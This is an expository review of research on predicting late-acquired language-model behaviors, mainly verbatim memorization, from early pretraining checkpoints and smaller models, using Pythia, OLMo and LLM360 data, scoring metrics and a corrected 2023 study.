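# Predicting late-acquired behaviors of language models from early pretraining checkpoints

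## What counts as a forecast of a late behavior

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train one for weeks or months and save copies along the way. Researchers use an early copy to try to estimate what the finished model will do: which passages of its training text it will recite, which abilities it will have and when they will appear, and how it will tend to behave. A late behavior is something the finished model does that an early copy does not yet do reliably, if at all.

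Forecasting late behaviors is of practical interest in large part because training is slow and expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base training of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors. Including later training, the total cost was about $2.75 million. A developer who knew in the first week that the model would recite private records could change the data while most of the run was still ahead. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) observes that laboratories already routinely forecast the overall prediction error and use it to plan runs and to notice when one goes wrong. It argues that the field has no comparable forecasts for capabilities, biases or safety-relevant behavior.

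### Pretraining, loss and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the training text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network, starting from random weights, predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimizer slightly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. In the *Pythia* models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which were trained for research on learning, a step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and 143,000 steps add up to about 300 billion tokens. Newer models train on far more text; four of the six in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on 22 trillion tokens each.

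After pretraining, developers usually continue training on a smaller, more selective mix of text (midtraining), which produces a base model. Post-training on example conversations and with reinforcement learning can then change the model's behavior considerably. A forecast made during pretraining therefore has to specify whether it is about the base model or the product that people will use.

The prediction error has a standard measure, the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

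L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6.

Because the loss is an average, it can hide sudden changes. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 6 to 1. The average falls by only 0.005, too little to notice on a curve that lies between 2 and 3 and varies from batch to batch. Hundreds of such drops, spread over the run, add up to a smooth decline. Biderman and colleagues point to evidence that breakthroughs in single skills become visible when researchers split the loss by type of example. Part of the suddenness may come from the tests, since an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying probabilities rise gradually, and researchers dispute how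 large that part is.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) note in *LLM360* that developers save checkpoints to recover from faults. If the optimizer's internal state comes with the weights, anyone can resume training from that point, on the same data or different data.

### Public models with saved checkpoints

Many developers publish only the final weights, or nothing. Research on early checkpoints relies on three model families whose developers also publish intermediate checkpoints and the training text.

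Pythia is a set of language models from the research group EleutherAI, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one at the random start, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. A companion tool rebuilds the exact batch for any step, so researchers can check whether a sentence appeared in training before a given checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention specializes during training, describes nine more Pythia runs per model, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

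The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), included models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, more than 500 checkpoints saved at intervals of 1,000 steps, the full training corpus, and tools for inspecting the data a model was trained on at each step. Its successor, Olmo 3, extends this to every later training stage, including reinforcement learning.

LLM360's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, each have 6.7 billion parameters. Amber has 360 checkpoints over 1.26 trillion tokens, about one per 3.5 billion tokens. CrystalCoder, trained on English and code, has 143. Next came *K2-V2* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and then the K2-Horizon models, which have 380 checkpoints in total and the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Within each of two pairs of K2-Horizon models, both models were trained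 on identical batches, so researchers can compare sizes and architectures with the data held fixed.

Evaluating a series of checkpoints can only show that an event happened between two neighboring evaluations, and researchers often skip most checkpoints because evaluating them takes a lot of computing. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 21 evaluation points for the first stage of Olmo 3, with none between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000. An ability that first shows up at step 1,024,000 could have arrived anywhere in that gap, which covers 36% of the stage. Roughly doubling the interval each time works well for studying early learning, but it makes late events hard to date.

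### Four targets

Memorization of a specific text is the easiest target to define. A training text is memorized, or k-extractable, if the model reproduces it word for word when given the k tokens that precede it. The forecast is a yes or no for each text, and a single training run provides millions of cases. The first large test used the Pythia models.

An ability first appears at most once in each training run, so a forecast can predict when. For example, it might give the step or token count at which a model will first add two-digit numbers correctly. Some changes come well into training. Biderman and colleagues found that in Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task correlates with how often the task's terms occur in the training text, but only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training.

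Abilities can also fade. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how strongly the smallest Pythia model looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token in order to copy what followed it. The score rose to 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast that ends with the first success would have counted this model as a success despite the later decline. Scores within one run can also move in different directions. During Amber's training, Liu and colleagues saw results rise steadily on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and drift down on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Results on the knowledge test MMLU first fell and then rose, so a straight line through the early checkpoints would have wrongly predicted a continued decline.

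Dispositions are harder to specify than capabilities. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as flattering a user or admitting ignorance. A checkpoint that writes insecure code shows a disposition only if it can also write secure code, and early checkpoints often cannot write either. Post-training then acts on these same tendencies. A forecast of a disposition therefore has to specify the prompts, the measure and the training stage, or nobody can later tell whether it came true.

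### The same run or a smaller model

Each of the four targets can be forecast from the early part of the same training run or from smaller models. A within-run forecast draws on the same data, data order and random seed as the outcome it predicts, but the developer has already started paying for the run. A forecast from smaller models can be made before the large run begins, and developers rely on it for decisions they cannot postpone. The K2-Horizon team, for example, chose its mix of training data using benchmark scores predicted for the full scale rather than scores measured in small trials.

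Small models can be poor guides to late behaviors because they score no better than chance on some tasks, and such a score contains little information about when a larger model will do better. Ettinger and colleagues found this when they used small runs to guide the design of Olmo 3, and they turned to substitute measures for those tasks. An early checkpoint of the large model can also score at chance, but it at least shares the large model's architecture and training history. Biderman and Khan's group cite the memorization work on Pythia as a case in which partly trained models predicted better than small, fully trained ones.

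### Dating the arrival of an ability

To predict a date one must first define it. The emergence time is the first checkpoint at which a score passes a stated threshold, and the threshold comes in two versions. Write a(t) for a model's accuracy at step t:

absolute: t* = min { t : a(t) ≥ θ }

relative: t* = min { t : a(t) ≥ α · max a }

The threshold is either a fixed accuracy θ, such as 50% (the absolute version), or a fraction α of the best score that the model itself ever reaches (the relative version).

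The choice between a relative and an absolute threshold affects which models count as having acquired an ability, and when. Suppose a weak model never gets beyond 8% on a task, a strong one ends at 90%, and α is one half. The weak model then "acquires" the ability at 4% accuracy, possibly early in training, and the strong one at 45%. With θ at 50%, the weak model never acquires it, which is the sensible result. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which models acquire several dozen simple skills, across 36 pairs of models. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Under absolute thresholds, the average correlation was 0.86 at θ = 50%, and 0.79 when models had to hold θ = 80% for three checkpoints in a row. Under relative thresholds, it fell to 0.53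 and 0.50. They suggest this is because a weak model can meet a relative threshold without any real competence.

A threshold set relative to a model's best score cannot date a behavior during training, because the best score isn't known until the run is over. It is also sensitive to outliers. Howe had dated the event at 50% of each run's maximum, and a single outlying score late in one Pythia run distorted the date. Howe then switched to absolute criteria and, in new training runs, required two consecutive evaluations above the threshold. Choosing an absolute threshold still requires judgment, since changing it changes the date. It has to be clearly above the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options.

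### Scoring the prediction

Precision and recall are suitable measures for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a finished model has memorized 100 of 10,000 texts, and a forecaster working from an early checkpoint flags 80, 60 of them correctly. Precision, the share of flagged texts that the model memorizes, is 60/80, or 75%. Recall, the share of memorized texts that the forecaster flagged, is 60/100, or 60%. Plain accuracy is useless here because a forecaster who flags nothing is correct on 99% of the texts. Someone who wants to remove sensitive passages before the model memorizes them needs high recall and may accept low precision.

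Dated events need other measures. Howe objects, with some justification, that earlier work on warning signs reported signals without scoring them as forecasts. In Howe's scheme, a forecaster watches the run during training and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm. An alarm after the event scores zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event in which the forecaster raised an alarm.

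A forecaster can also state a range, such as "between steps 5,000 and 5,300". Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the behavior appears within the stated range, and for a 90% interval it should be close to 90%. Coverage means little without the width of the range, since a range that spans the whole run always contains the event. It is also unreliable when measured on only a few runs, because a method whose true coverage is 80% will get ten out of ten about one time in nine.

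### Ranking without warning

The table shows ten invented runs that differ only in their random seed. For each run, it lists the training step at which an ability appears and the steps at which two signals fire.

| Run | Ability appears | Late signal fires | Its lead | Early signal fires | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,100 | 900 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 5,150 | 50 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
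| 3 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 0 | 4,450 | 1,050 |
| 4 | 5,700 | 5,650 | 50 | 4,700 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 4,900 | 1,100 |
| 6 | 6,200 | 6,200 | 0 | 5,250 | 950 |
| 7 | 6,500 | 6,450 | 50 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 6,800 | 6,800 | 0 | 5,750 | 1,050 |
| 9 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 6,100 | 900 |
| 10 | 7,400 | 7,350 | 50 | 6,350 | 1,050 |

Both signals put the runs in the right order, so both have a rank correlation of 1 with the event. The late signal is a detector. It fires because the ability is arriving, so its median lead is zero. The early signal has a median lead of 1,000 steps, which gives a developer time to act. Rank correlation cannot separate the two because it depends only on order, which doesn't change when every alarm shifts by the same number of steps.

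Rank correlation alone doesn't show whether a signal appears early enough to count as a forecast. Howe preregistered it as the metric, then found that a rule based on training loss tied with an internal signal at 0.977 across 30 small models. The loss rule had a median lead of 50 steps, compared with 975 for the internal signal. Howe calls the loss rule "a nowcast, not a forecast" and now reports both correlation and lead.

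A forecaster who predicts that the ability will appear 925 to 1,075 steps after the early signal's alarm is right in seven of the ten runs, too few to support a claim of 90% coverage. Widening the range to 900 to 1,100 steps captures all ten, but the forecaster would be choosing the range after seeing the answers. To test the wider range fairly, the forecaster would need to fix it and apply it to new runs.

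### Runs in which nothing happens

Every run in the table ends with the ability present, so the table cannot show how often a signal raises false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at step 4,000 in every run, whatever the model is doing, misses nothing and has a median lead of 2,100 steps, twice that of the early signal. A check of the ranking would expose this rule, because its alarms all come at the same step. But the early signal could still reflect an internal change that precedes the ability wherever it appears and also occurs in models that never acquire it. The signal would then pass the checks on ranking, lead and coverage, and only runs in which the ability never appears could show that it does not predict which models will acquire it.

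Howe classifies runs without the event by why it is absent. Some stopped too soon, so an alarm in them may have been correct. In others, the model settled into a different internal solution. The clearest cases are runs in which a researcher deliberately prevented the event, by removing the data that teach the ability or by using a network too shallow to support it. Howe asks for at least five runs without the event in both the fitting set and the test set. Five is a low minimum, because a rule that gives false alarms in a fifth of such runs still has about a one-in-three chance of giving none in five runs.

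The public model families offer little help with this. Howe objects that they contain no blocked runs and only one run per configuration. The extra Pythia seeds partly address the second objection but not the first, because they repeat the same recipe, and an ability that the recipe reliably produces will presumably appear in all of them. The shortage of cases without the event affects the four targets unequally. One run is enough to measure false alarms about memorization, because every text the model fails to memorize is such a case. For an ability or a disposition, each run is only one case, and the developer of a frontier model usually has only one run.

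## Predicting memorized sequences from partly trained models

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether developers can predict which training texts a model will recite. Earlier researchers had measured how much models memorize overall and how that amount grows with model size, but an overall rate doesn't show whether a model will recite a particular medical record. The study based its predictions on either an early checkpoint of the same run or a smaller model fully trained on the same data, both of which take less compute than training the full model. Neither method predicted this well, although a first draft of the paper reported that early checkpoints did.

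### The engineer's problem

In the study's scenario, an engineer is about to train a model with billions of parameters. The training data include a few texts that the finished model should not reproduce word for word. The engineer wants to predict early, and with little compute, whether the model will reproduce them, and can inspect the order of the data, save checkpoints at any point and train small test models first.

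Biderman and colleagues give two reasons why deleting sensitive texts before training isn't enough. Filters for personal information miss some of it, and developers may want a model to learn from a text, such as a copyrighted work, without reproducing it. Removing duplicates from the training data lowers the average amount of memorization but doesn't protect any particular text. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights, tends to make pretrained models worse. A filter on the output can block exact copies, but users can easily get around it, and it doesn't change the weights. Developers also don't want to prevent all memorization, because a model that remembered no details from its training text would have to make up facts.

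### Measuring memorization

The study tests whether strings are k-extractable, where k is the number of tokens in the prompt. Suppose the training data contain "Their email address is me@alice.com". If the model continues the prompt "Their email address" with "is me@alice.com", the string is 3-extractable, counting each word as one token. A longer prompt gives the model more context, so a model may reproduce a text after a 32-token prompt but not after a three-token one.

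Biderman and colleagues gave the models 32 tokens and compared the next 32 with the original. The models generated greedily, which means that they always output the most probable next token, so chance plays no part in the result. The memorization score is the share of positions at which the output matches the original:

score(M, N) = (1/N) Σ 1(Sⱼ = Gⱼ), summed over j = M + 1, …, M + N.

S is the training text, G is the model's output, and M and N are the lengths of the prompt and the continuation (both 32 here). The term 1(Sⱼ = Gⱼ) is 1 if the tokens at position j match and 0 otherwise. A text counts as memorized only if its score is exactly 1.

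Because the score compares tokens position by position, one extra word can lower it sharply. In one of the paper's invented examples, a court record continues "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Only the first three of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.3, although the output still reveals the name and the trial. The study therefore measures exact recitation and can miss leaks of content.

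Testing also takes a lot of compute. Running a text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing all the training data at seven checkpoints would have taken more than the training itself. Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,049-token sequence, about 3% of the text. This reduces the compute for testing one checkpoint to about 1% of a full training run, but it misses memorized passages that begin later in a sequence. An engineer with only a few thousand sensitive texts could test all of them in full, and nearly all of the compute would go to training the test model.

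### Misses and false alarms

The study predicts that the finished model will recite a text in full if a checkpoint or a small model does, and that it won't otherwise.

A false alarm wastes a cheap, partly trained model that the engineer could have gone on training. After a miss, the engineer pays for the full run and gets a model that may leak the text and that the developer may have to discard. Suppose the full run costs 1 and the engineer must decide after 16% of it. Stopping wastes 0.16, and going on wastes 1 if the finished model is unusable. Stopping is therefore better whenever the chance of that is above 16%, assuming that a restart without the text solves the problem. The harm from a leak would lower the threshold. Because misses do so much more damage than false alarms, Biderman and colleagues judge their forecasts mainly by recall.

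### What the checkpoints missed

The study used Pythia because no other public model family was suitable at the time. Cerebras-GPT had no intermediate checkpoints, some of the BLOOM models had only three, and the training data of the GPT-Neo models differed slightly between models. For most experiments, the researchers tested seven checkpoints at roughly even intervals, after 23, 44, 65, 85, 105, 126 and 146 million sequences, the last being the finished model. The table shows how well the other six predicted the finished model for the two largest sizes.

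| Sequences seen (millions) | Share of the run | 6.9B precision | 6.9B recall | 12B precision | 12B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 | 30% | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 | 44% | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 | 58% | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 | 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 126 | 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

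The finished 12B model could still reproduce 92% of the sequences that its first checkpoint could, but these made up only half of what the finished model had memorized. That share, the recall, did not pass 0.9 until the sixth checkpoint, after 126 million training sequences. In a 47-day run like that of Olmo 3, the first checkpoint would come after about a week and the sixth after about 40 days, when stopping would save only about a week.

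Recall is low mainly because early checkpoints reproduce too few texts. Recall divided by precision equals the number of texts a checkpoint reproduces divided by the number the finished model reproduces. For the 12B model at 23 million sequences, this ratio is 0.500/0.918, or about 54%, so recall could not have exceeded 54% even if every prediction had been correct.

This suggests that the rule is too strict for the engineer's purpose, since it flags only texts that the checkpoint already reproduces perfectly. An engineer who tolerates false alarms could flag every text with a score above, say, 0.5. This would raise recall or leave it unchanged, but would probably lower precision. Biderman and colleagues required a score of 1 in all their precision and recall tables, so their results don't show how much a looser rule would help, or whether a different signal, such as the gradient a text produces,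 would do better.

The finished 12B model memorized 1.62% of all sequences, or about 2.4 million. If a recall of 0.5 holds across all of them, a text that the first checkpoint cannot reproduce still has about a 0.8% chance of ending up memorized, so a clean result only halves the risk.

### The correction

The first draft of the paper reported the opposite result. It gave a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.918 for the 12B model's first checkpoint. The published version swaps these two numbers, and does the same in every other row for that model. Precision and recall differ only in their denominators, so code that confused the predicted cases with the true ones would produce this swap. Biderman and colleagues attribute the mistake to an error in their analysis code but don't describe the error.

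The swap reversed the practical advice. The draft said that if an early checkpoint failed to recite a text, engineers could trust that the finished model would also fail, and that partly trained models predicted much better than smaller finished ones. It recommended training as large a model as possible for a small number of steps. The published version concludes that, at equal compute, checkpoints are about as ineffective as small models, and for most compute budgets it recommends a small model trained for longer.

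The earlier conclusion is still in circulation. EleutherAI's web page for *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* still showed the old abstract in June 2026. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite the study as a success for partly trained models, but only the study's draft supports that claim. Later in the position paper, they call the 2023 method insufficient and the core question still open, which fits the corrected results.

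### Smaller models at the same cost

The next table shows how well each smaller, fully trained Pythia model predicted which texts the 12B model would memorize. The cost column gives each model's training compute as a share of the 12B model's.

| Finished model | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
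| 1.0B | 8.3% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 11.7% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 23.3% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 57.5% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

The smallest model memorizes few texts, but the 12B model also memorizes nearly all of them. Larger models predict the 12B model's memorization with higher recall and slightly lower precision. Even the 6.9B model misses a fifth of the texts that the 12B model memorizes. Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorization" for cases where a large model memorizes a text and this could not be predicted from smaller models.

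The costs come from a standard approximation:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. A full run of the 12B model takes 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.2 × 10²² operations. By 23 million sequences, the model has processed 47 billion tokens at a cost of 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, 16% of the full run. Training the 1.4B model to the end takes 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 12%. The small model is cheaper and has the higher recall, 0.554 compared with 0.500.

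Smaller finished models also have higher recall than partly trained 12B checkpoints at larger compute budgets. The finished 2.8B model takes 23% of the compute of the full 12B run and reaches a recall of 0.658, while the 12B checkpoint at 30% of the run reaches 0.575. At a little under 60% of the compute, the finished 6.9B model reaches 0.795 and the 12B checkpoint reaches 0.711. The 12B checkpoints reach higher recall only after 70% of the run, and no smaller Pythia model takes that much compute to train.

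This comparison is somewhat unfair to checkpoints. If testing a checkpoint reveals no problem, training continues from it, and the only extra compute is what the test used. Training a small model always takes extra compute, although a developer may also have a use for that model as a product. An engineer who expects to find no problem could therefore reasonably prefer the checkpoint, despite its lower recall.

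Two further tests gave similar results. The first checked whether requiring only 32 matching tokens was too lenient. If a model had a fixed chance of getting each token right, perfect scores would be rare, and the model would make a mistake soon after the 32nd token in most texts that passed. Biderman and colleagues instead found a sharp spike at a score of 1 for the 12B model, and they infer that it can usually continue a memorized text well past 32 tokens. When they required twice as many matching tokens, recall fell from 0.554 to 0.497 for the 1.4B model and from 0.795 to 0.775 for the 6.9B model.

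They also repeated the analysis on the Pythia models trained without near-duplicates, which memorize slightly less. There, recall is 0.523 for the first 12B checkpoint and 0.535 for the finished 1.4B model. The small model's lead has nearly disappeared, though training it still takes less compute. Both sets of models share an architecture and much of their training text, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about other developers' models.

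### Which texts the figures cover

Comparing checkpoints with smaller models requires figures that cover the same texts, and it's unclear from the paper whether they do. Biderman and colleagues counted only the first 23 million sequences in their heat maps of how much the texts memorized at different checkpoints overlap, because the earliest checkpoint had seen no others. They don't say whether this limit also applies to the precision and recall figures for checkpoints, and they mention no limit for the smaller models. They do compare the two sets of figures directly, noting that the first 12B checkpoint has lower recall than the finished 6.9B model.

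Whether the checkpoint figures cover the whole dataset or only the first 23 million sequences matters to an engineer who can choose when the model trains on sensitive texts. If they cover the whole dataset, the first checkpoint had not yet trained on 84% of the texts. It could still complete some of those, because text recurs and follows templates. In the position paper, Biderman and colleagues report that when models seem to have memorized such texts after one exposure, they have often reconstructed them from a pattern. But many of the memorized texts that the checkpoint missed would be ones it had not yet trained on, and the engineer could avoid those misses by putting the sensitive texts first. If the figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, the checkpoint missed half of the memorized texts after training on all of them, and putting the sensitive texts first would not solve the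 problem.

One figure in the draft favors the whole-dataset interpretation. Of the texts that the 12B model had been trained on but had not memorized by its first checkpoint, it later memorized only 0.078%, compared with 1.26% of the training data overall. If both rates are right, the checkpoint's recall on the texts already used in training would be about 0.94. This is weak evidence, because the published version omits the 0.078% figure and the draft's main checkpoint table was wrong.

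Unread text can't explain all the misses, at least when a model reads part of its data twice. The evidence comes from the run without near-duplicates and doesn't depend on the draft. According to the Pythia documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the deduplicated text is 207 billion tokens long, and the models went through it about one and a half times. One pass is about 101 million sequences, so the 12B model had read everything at least once by the checkpoint at 105 million sequences. Its recall there was 0.820. The model had already read the other 18% of the texts it eventually memorized but could not yet recite them.

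### Irregular scaling curves

Researchers who study scaling usually find that quantities such as the loss follow a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. They can then extend the line from small runs to predict a large one. Biderman and colleagues plotted precision and recall this way for checkpoints of all eight model sizes, using each to predict which sequences the finished 12B model would memorize, and found no straight lines. Precision was more irregular than recall, with the 12B checkpoints behaving quite unlike the smaller models.

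For recall, the best size of test model depends on the compute budget. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, larger models predict better than smaller ones trained with the same compute. Between about 1% and 10%, size makes no difference. From about 10%, the smallest model that the engineer can train with the available compute predicts best.

With 12% of the compute used for the 12B run, one can train the 1.4B model on all 300 billion tokens, the 2.8B model on half of them, or the 12B model on about 35 billion. At this compute budget, training on more of the data evidently helps prediction more than matching the target model's size. One likely reason is that a model cannot have memorized a text before training on it or a copy of it. That would not explain why the order is reversed at budgets below 1%, and the paper offers no explanation.

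### Putting sensitive texts first

For budgets above about 1% of the full run, Biderman and colleagues recommend the smallest model that can use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the final run will. With a budget of 12%, this means training the 1.4B model to the end, which on the published figures still misses 45% of the texts that the 12B model memorizes. They also recommend putting the sensitive texts at the start of the test run, so that even a short run includes them.

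The advice about order relies on the Pythia project's first experiments, which found that a text's position in training had no effect on whether the model memorized it. The Pythia researchers had expected models to be more likely to memorize texts they saw later. Biderman and colleagues report in the position paper that later work with better methods has confirmed that expectation.

If a model is more likely to memorize texts it is trained on late, a test run that starts with the sensitive texts will underestimate the risk whenever the full run reaches them near the end. The engineer would then get more misses, which are the worse kind of error. Putting the sensitive texts first in the full run too would remove this mismatch, and might itself make the model less likely to memorize them. The small model would still not be a good predictor, because the gaps in recall between model sizes appeared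 even though every Pythia model was trained on the same texts in the same order.

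## How memorization shifts during training, and what gradients reveal early

The 2023 forecasts relied on exact recitation at a single checkpoint and missed about half of the texts that the finished model memorized. One reason is that models memorize texts, forget them and later memorize them again (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024), so a single test can miss a text that the model has temporarily forgotten. More recent studies follow individual texts across checkpoints, and one of them uses gradients to predict which texts a model will memorize.

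### Texts that disappear and come back

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) followed texts through part of the training of Pythia-1B and Amber. It used texts that the model had been trained on only once and that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original length. The compression test filters out repetitive strings, which models memorize easily but which rarely contain anything sensitive.

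They gave the model 32 tokens and measured the Levenshtein distance between its next 64 tokens and the original text. This distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Unlike the score in the 2023 study, it counts an extra token as a single edit.

Duan and colleagues tested Pythia-1B checkpoints every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000, or 7% to 30% of the run. The model memorized very few of the texts. For individual texts, the distance from the original rose and fell, with decreases about as common as increases, and the average showed no trend. The distances did not spread out over time as they would in a random walk, and a statistical test rejected a random walk for both models (p < 10⁻⁸). They infer that some texts stay in the weights after the model trains on them once, and that later training mostly affects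 whether the model outputs them.

They call this latent memorization. To test it, they selected texts for which the model's output was more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 but came within 10 edits at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They then added a little random noise to every weight of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the closest output for each text. This reduced the distances to about those of the model at step 19,000. The same procedure did not recover texts that the model never memorized or texts it had not yet read, so the 200 attempts alone cannot explain the result. Drawing 200 random outputs from the unaltered model at each of four temperature settings did not reliably recover the latent texts either.

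The claim that these texts return without further exposure is less secure. The paper's two examples, an automated reply in an Ubuntu chat channel and a website's product disclaimer, look like templates, and a model probably reads many near-copies of such texts. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing texts that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training text, but a template with shorter fixed passages would get through that filter.

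The study's most useful finding for forecasting is that latent texts have a much lower loss than unmemorized ones. Measuring the loss takes one pass through the model, which requires far less compute than testing 200 altered copies. The study doesn't estimate how common latent texts are, so it's unclear how many of the misses in 2023 they would explain.

### Data from the end of training

When a text appears in training also affects whether the finished model can reproduce it. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) follows OLMo 2 13B through pretraining, the final cooldown phase, and merging (averaging the weights of several trained models). Memorization increased with repetition, but texts introduced in the cooldown were significantly easier to extract than earlier texts, even though the model had trained on them fewer times in total. An early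 checkpoint hasn't trained on any of the cooldown data, so testing which texts it can reproduce will miss many of these cases.

The merged model often recited more text than any of the models averaged to make it, although its loss suggested less overfitting. Averaging adds no training data, so a forecast based only on the training data would miss this increase. Latent memorization may partly explain it, though this is untested. Averaging shifts all the weights slightly, and Duan and colleagues showed that small shifts can make a model recite texts again.

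Two other lines of work support an effect of order or time. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues for whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of the first model's training texts with the probabilities the second model assigns to them. It works even after fine-tuning, so the order of the data must leave a lasting trace in the weights. In a more controlled experiment, described in Ai2's *studying how models learn*, Hoyeon Chang and colleagues resumed training from OLMo checkpoints and inserted new facts into the data. The models learned the facts and later forgot them.

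In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models for several passes over the same data and found that recent exposure alone did not determine what the models memorized. They attribute memorization largely to pattern recognition. Because every text recurs in each pass, its position in the training order may matter less than in a run that includes most texts only once.

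The OLMo 2 result gives the engineer with sensitive texts a reason to keep them out of the cooldown. It also limits what experiments on Pythia can show, because those models were trained on a single shuffled collection, with no separate final phase on new data.

### Splitting a change in loss into parts

Recitation is a late sign of memorization, because the model must get every token right. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for earlier signs by using gradients to study how each training update changes the loss on a text. The gradient of a text's loss contains one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. The optimizer updates the weights using the gradients of the texts in the current batch.

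One update has several parts. Each training text in the batch contributes one. Momentum, a running average of earlier gradients, contributes another, and so does weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. For a text x, the change in loss from step s to step s + 1 is the sum of the effects of these parts:

ℓ(θₛ₊₁; x) − ℓ(θₛ; x) = Σ I(ρ), summed over all parts ρ of the update,

I(ρ) = −‖Φ‖ · ‖u(ρ)‖ · cos(Φ, u(ρ)).

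Here ℓ(θ; x) is the loss on x for a model with weights θ, and u(ρ) is what part ρ subtracts from the weights. Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Averaging makes the sum exact, while using only the gradient at the starting point would make it approximate, because the gradient changes along the line. Eichin and colleagues compute the average from 100 points on the line.

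In words, each part of the update changes the text's loss by the product of three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ‖Φ‖, is how strongly the loss on the text reacts when the weights move.
- Update size, ‖u(ρ)‖, is how far this part moves the weights.
- Alignment, cos(Φ, u(ρ)), is how well the direction of the move suits the text. It ranges from −1 to 1. Positive alignment lowers the loss and negative alignment raises it.

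Suppose a text has a sensitivity of 2 (all numbers here are invented). A copy of it in the batch moves the weights by 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers the text's loss by 2 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.007. In each update, the other texts move the weights by 0.05 with an alignment of −0.006, which raises the loss by 0.0006, and weight decay adds another 0.0001. Ten updates without a copy therefore cancel the gain from one copy. If the alignment with the other texts and with weight decay were zero, the gain would last.

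EleutherAI did not release the optimizer's internal state with the Pythia checkpoints, so Eichin and colleagues could not reconstruct the real updates. Instead, they simulated an update at each checkpoint, using the text under study and 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data. They left out momentum and estimated the optimizer's scaling for each weight from 256 other sequences. The split is exact for the simulated update, which only approximates the real one. But simulation lets them measure how a text would affect the model before the model is trained on it.

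### Recited and recollected texts

Eichin and colleagues sorted memorized texts by how often the 32 tokens after the prompt occur in the training data, using Prashanth and colleagues' 2025 classification. Recited texts have more than five copies, and recollected texts have up to five. They counted copies in the version of the training data without near-duplicates, where passages can still recur in documents that otherwise differ. They excluded code and texts with repeating passages because a model can continue those from the pattern. For comparison, they used two groups of texts that the finished model cannot reproduce, one with up to five copies and one with more.

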